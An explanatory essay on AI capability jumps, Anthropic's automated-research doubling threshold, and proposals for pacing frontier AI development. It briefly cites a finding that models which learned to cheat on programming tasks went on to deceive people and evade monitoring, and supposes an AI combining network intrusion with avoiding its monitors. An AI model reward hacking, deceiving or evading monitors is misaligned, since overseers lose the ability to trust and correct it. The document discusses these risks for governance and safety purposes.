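If a model might have a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked, developers have to test it before anyone uses it, including their own staff. An agent working inside the company may already have access to its code and networks. Developers also have to decide before testing which results would make them stop, because a company that has just paid for a very expensive training run has strong reasons to explain away a bad result.

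The third precaution is a safety margin, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview give a rough idea of its size. Suppose a company decides that models scoring 170 on an index like the AECI need much stronger safeguards, and that it releases a model every three months. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, each model gains 3.4 points, and measurement error could hide about 3.3 more. A company that expects gradual progress should therefore have the safeguards ready when its current model reaches 170 − 3.4 − 3.3, or about 163. To allow for another 5.8-point jump like Mythos Preview's, it would need them ready at about 157.5. That is roughly five months earlier, and if no jump came, the company would have paid for early readiness it didn't need.

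A safety margin on a general capability index offers much less protection against a narrow ability that appears suddenly. For example, Mythos Preview's lead in attacking Firefox was far larger than its lead on the index.

Holding a model back has its own risks. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that defenders need them, for example to secure important computer systems before other people's AI attacks them. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected partners was a compromise between holding the model back and giving defenders access.

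OpenAI has always accepted that capabilities might jump. In the 2025 statement, the company said it might test risky models only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools made by an AI instead of the AI itself. By September 2026, Pachocki expected "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years, and wanted governments or auditors to enforce safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing.

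### Gradual progress can still be too fast

MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published a staff member's reply to OpenAI. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that progress is continuous if it follows its earlier trend, however steep. OpenAI predicts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. The reply treats this as centuries of change in a few years, which goes a little beyond what OpenAI wrote. The objection is still good, because people can foresee a change and be unable to cope with it.

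DeepMind's assumption allows for this case because it relates capability to research inputs, not to time. If AI systems multiplied research effort, capability could rise extremely fast without departing from the curve.

At twice the old rate, a developer would gain 5.8 points, the size of Mythos Preview's lead, in about eleven weeks without any jump. A committee that met every three months would have to consider at least that much change at each meeting, and a yearly review would have to cover nearly five times as much.

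Legislators work more slowly than AI developers. The EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024, a few months before o1-preview's release. By January 2025, Caputo (2025) was warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on leading AI models largely assumed developers would make progress by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead.

### The doubling threshold

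Companies usually write their advance commitments into safety frameworks, which name levels of capability and the precautions each one requires. Each threshold divides a continuous range of capability into two categories. This is useful because people can agree on a threshold before they know who will cross it. But the precautions then depend only on which side of the threshold a model falls, so a tiny difference near it can matter more than a large difference elsewhere.

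Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for a change in the rate of AI progress, and Zinner (2026) sets out its conditions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. AI capabilities must be improving fast enough to make two years of baseline progress in one year. The baseline takes into account both the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest lasting progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold.

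In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. That version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

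METR read the private version and calculated that one set of its figures implied a factor of 1.97. A company improving at 1.97 times the baseline rate falls short of a doubling by about five days' progress a year, and no one can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the same public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

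On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

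Counting expectations makes sense for a threshold of this type because a benchmark trend shows a faster pace only after the faster research has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, which were among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. It also did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

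Crossing the line doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, invest in ambitious security research and systematically assess its models' alignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own. The dispute over whether the figure was 1.97 or 2 therefore affected what the public and other companies knew more than what Anthropic had to do.

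### Dangers that need several abilities

Developers usually set thresholds one area at a time, for example for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. This can miss a danger that depends on abilities from several areas. Suppose an AI system could cause serious harm only if it broke into a network, carried out a long plan and avoided its monitors. Suppose also that the developer's threshold for each ability is an 80% success rate. If all three success rates rise from 20% to 60%, then under the product model the chance of doing all three rises 27-fold, from 0.8% to 22%, even though no ability has reached its threshold.

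The calculation assumes that the abilities are independent and that the developer has no other safeguards, so it shows only that such a gap is possible. Pachocki gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. He writes that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He also expects the line between misuse and independent misbehaviour to blur, as agents carrying out criminals' instructions go further than the criminals intended.

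Testing whole tasks would help, because a model has to combine many skills to finish one like the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed. But developers can't test every combination. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and GPT-4's results on *Skill-Mix* suggest that success on pairs is a poor guide to success on larger groups. An easier precaution would be to lower the threshold for one ability when a model is already strong in the others it would combine with. The threshold for automated research works a little like a whole-task test, since AI can double the pace of progress only if it does many parts of the job well.

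### What should a limit measure?

A threshold in one company's policy does little to slow its competitors. Developers and governments have therefore discussed shared limits, which must be based on a quantity that everyone can measure.

Training compute is the easiest measure to check in advance, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers may still train such models, but they have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

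A fixed limit on training compute would soon go out of date. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ today. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A training limit also doesn't cover the computing power that a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

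Pretraining loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. When Pachocki released OpenAI's loss data, he proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He acknowledged that losses are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular dangers, and leave out progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

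Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning (RL). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of his figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

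A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's next objection is that a developer can change its measured loss by reorganising training or changing the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might find it hard to tell whether a developer had chosen an unusual tokenizer or training objective in order to change the measured loss.

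The remaining drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model because it can reward cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, cites Anthropic's finding, published in November 2025, that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations they had never trained on.

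The more progress comes from sources other than lower loss, the less a limit on loss could slow it. Ivanov concludes from open models that such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress if leading companies' models behave the same way, though the margin of error is wide. For Anthropic, halving the pace would roughly cancel the acceleration METR found.

A limit could also cause the kind of jump that developers fear. While it was in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them on their largest models. If companies later lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, those discoveries could be applied all at once, bringing progress back to near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and point out that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates one. They support Pachocki's proposal anyway, because it would provide more time and could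 be improved later, but they would prefer to restrict research on better training methods as well.

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The three quantities are much closer to what people worry about than loss is, but they are harder to measure. Lewis's objections apply to any index of overall capability, and the dispute over Anthropic's doubling threshold shows how hard it is to agree on how much AI is speeding up research.

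Capability tests can detect a dangerous ability directly, but only once a model exists and only if somebody thought to test for that ability. Developers could get more warning by setting thresholds for partial success, which weaker models often achieved in the Firefox test even when they failed to complete an attack.

Another option is to limit the research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and let an outside auditor check them. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

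This requires a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would be simple and impossible to evade, but would leave no room for safety research. They propose a narrower definition, though they would still rather count too much than too little.

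| What the limit applies to | When developers know the figure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient methods |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Gains from RL |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Abilities nobody tests for |
| Compute for capabilities research | Continuously, from logs | Advances that need little compute |

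The measures in the first and last rows limit the inputs to AI development, so they work best if approximate continuity holds. If a small amount of extra research could produce a large jump, developers could stay within such a limit and still be surprised. Loss limits and capability tests apply to the results, so they could catch a jump, but perhaps only after it had happened.

### Anthropic's delay and its two-week wait

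Anthropic has begun to slow down without waiting for an agreement. On November 30, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

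The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the forecasting model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. The effect is small largely because other research continues during the delay, so the postponed AI model can start with methods improved over those six weeks. But the estimate measures only lost time, and the delay could be much more useful than it suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

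Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on better models. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates how long each rule would delay two milestones if companies followed it from now on.

| Wait | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
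| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the lower row is based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the two-week wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay, because it applies to each new model and directly slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

Lifland and colleagues want to go much further. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because they think making very capable AI safe will take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. They disagree mostly about how long safety work takes and what rivals would do, so proof that progress was gradual would not settle the disagreement.

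Waiting before using a new model to help build its successor is useful whether or not progress is gradual. If progress is gradual, the wait slows the cycle of AI improving AI. If the new model is a jump in capability, the wait gives people time to find that out before the model is put to work. Two weeks may be too short for this second purpose, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.
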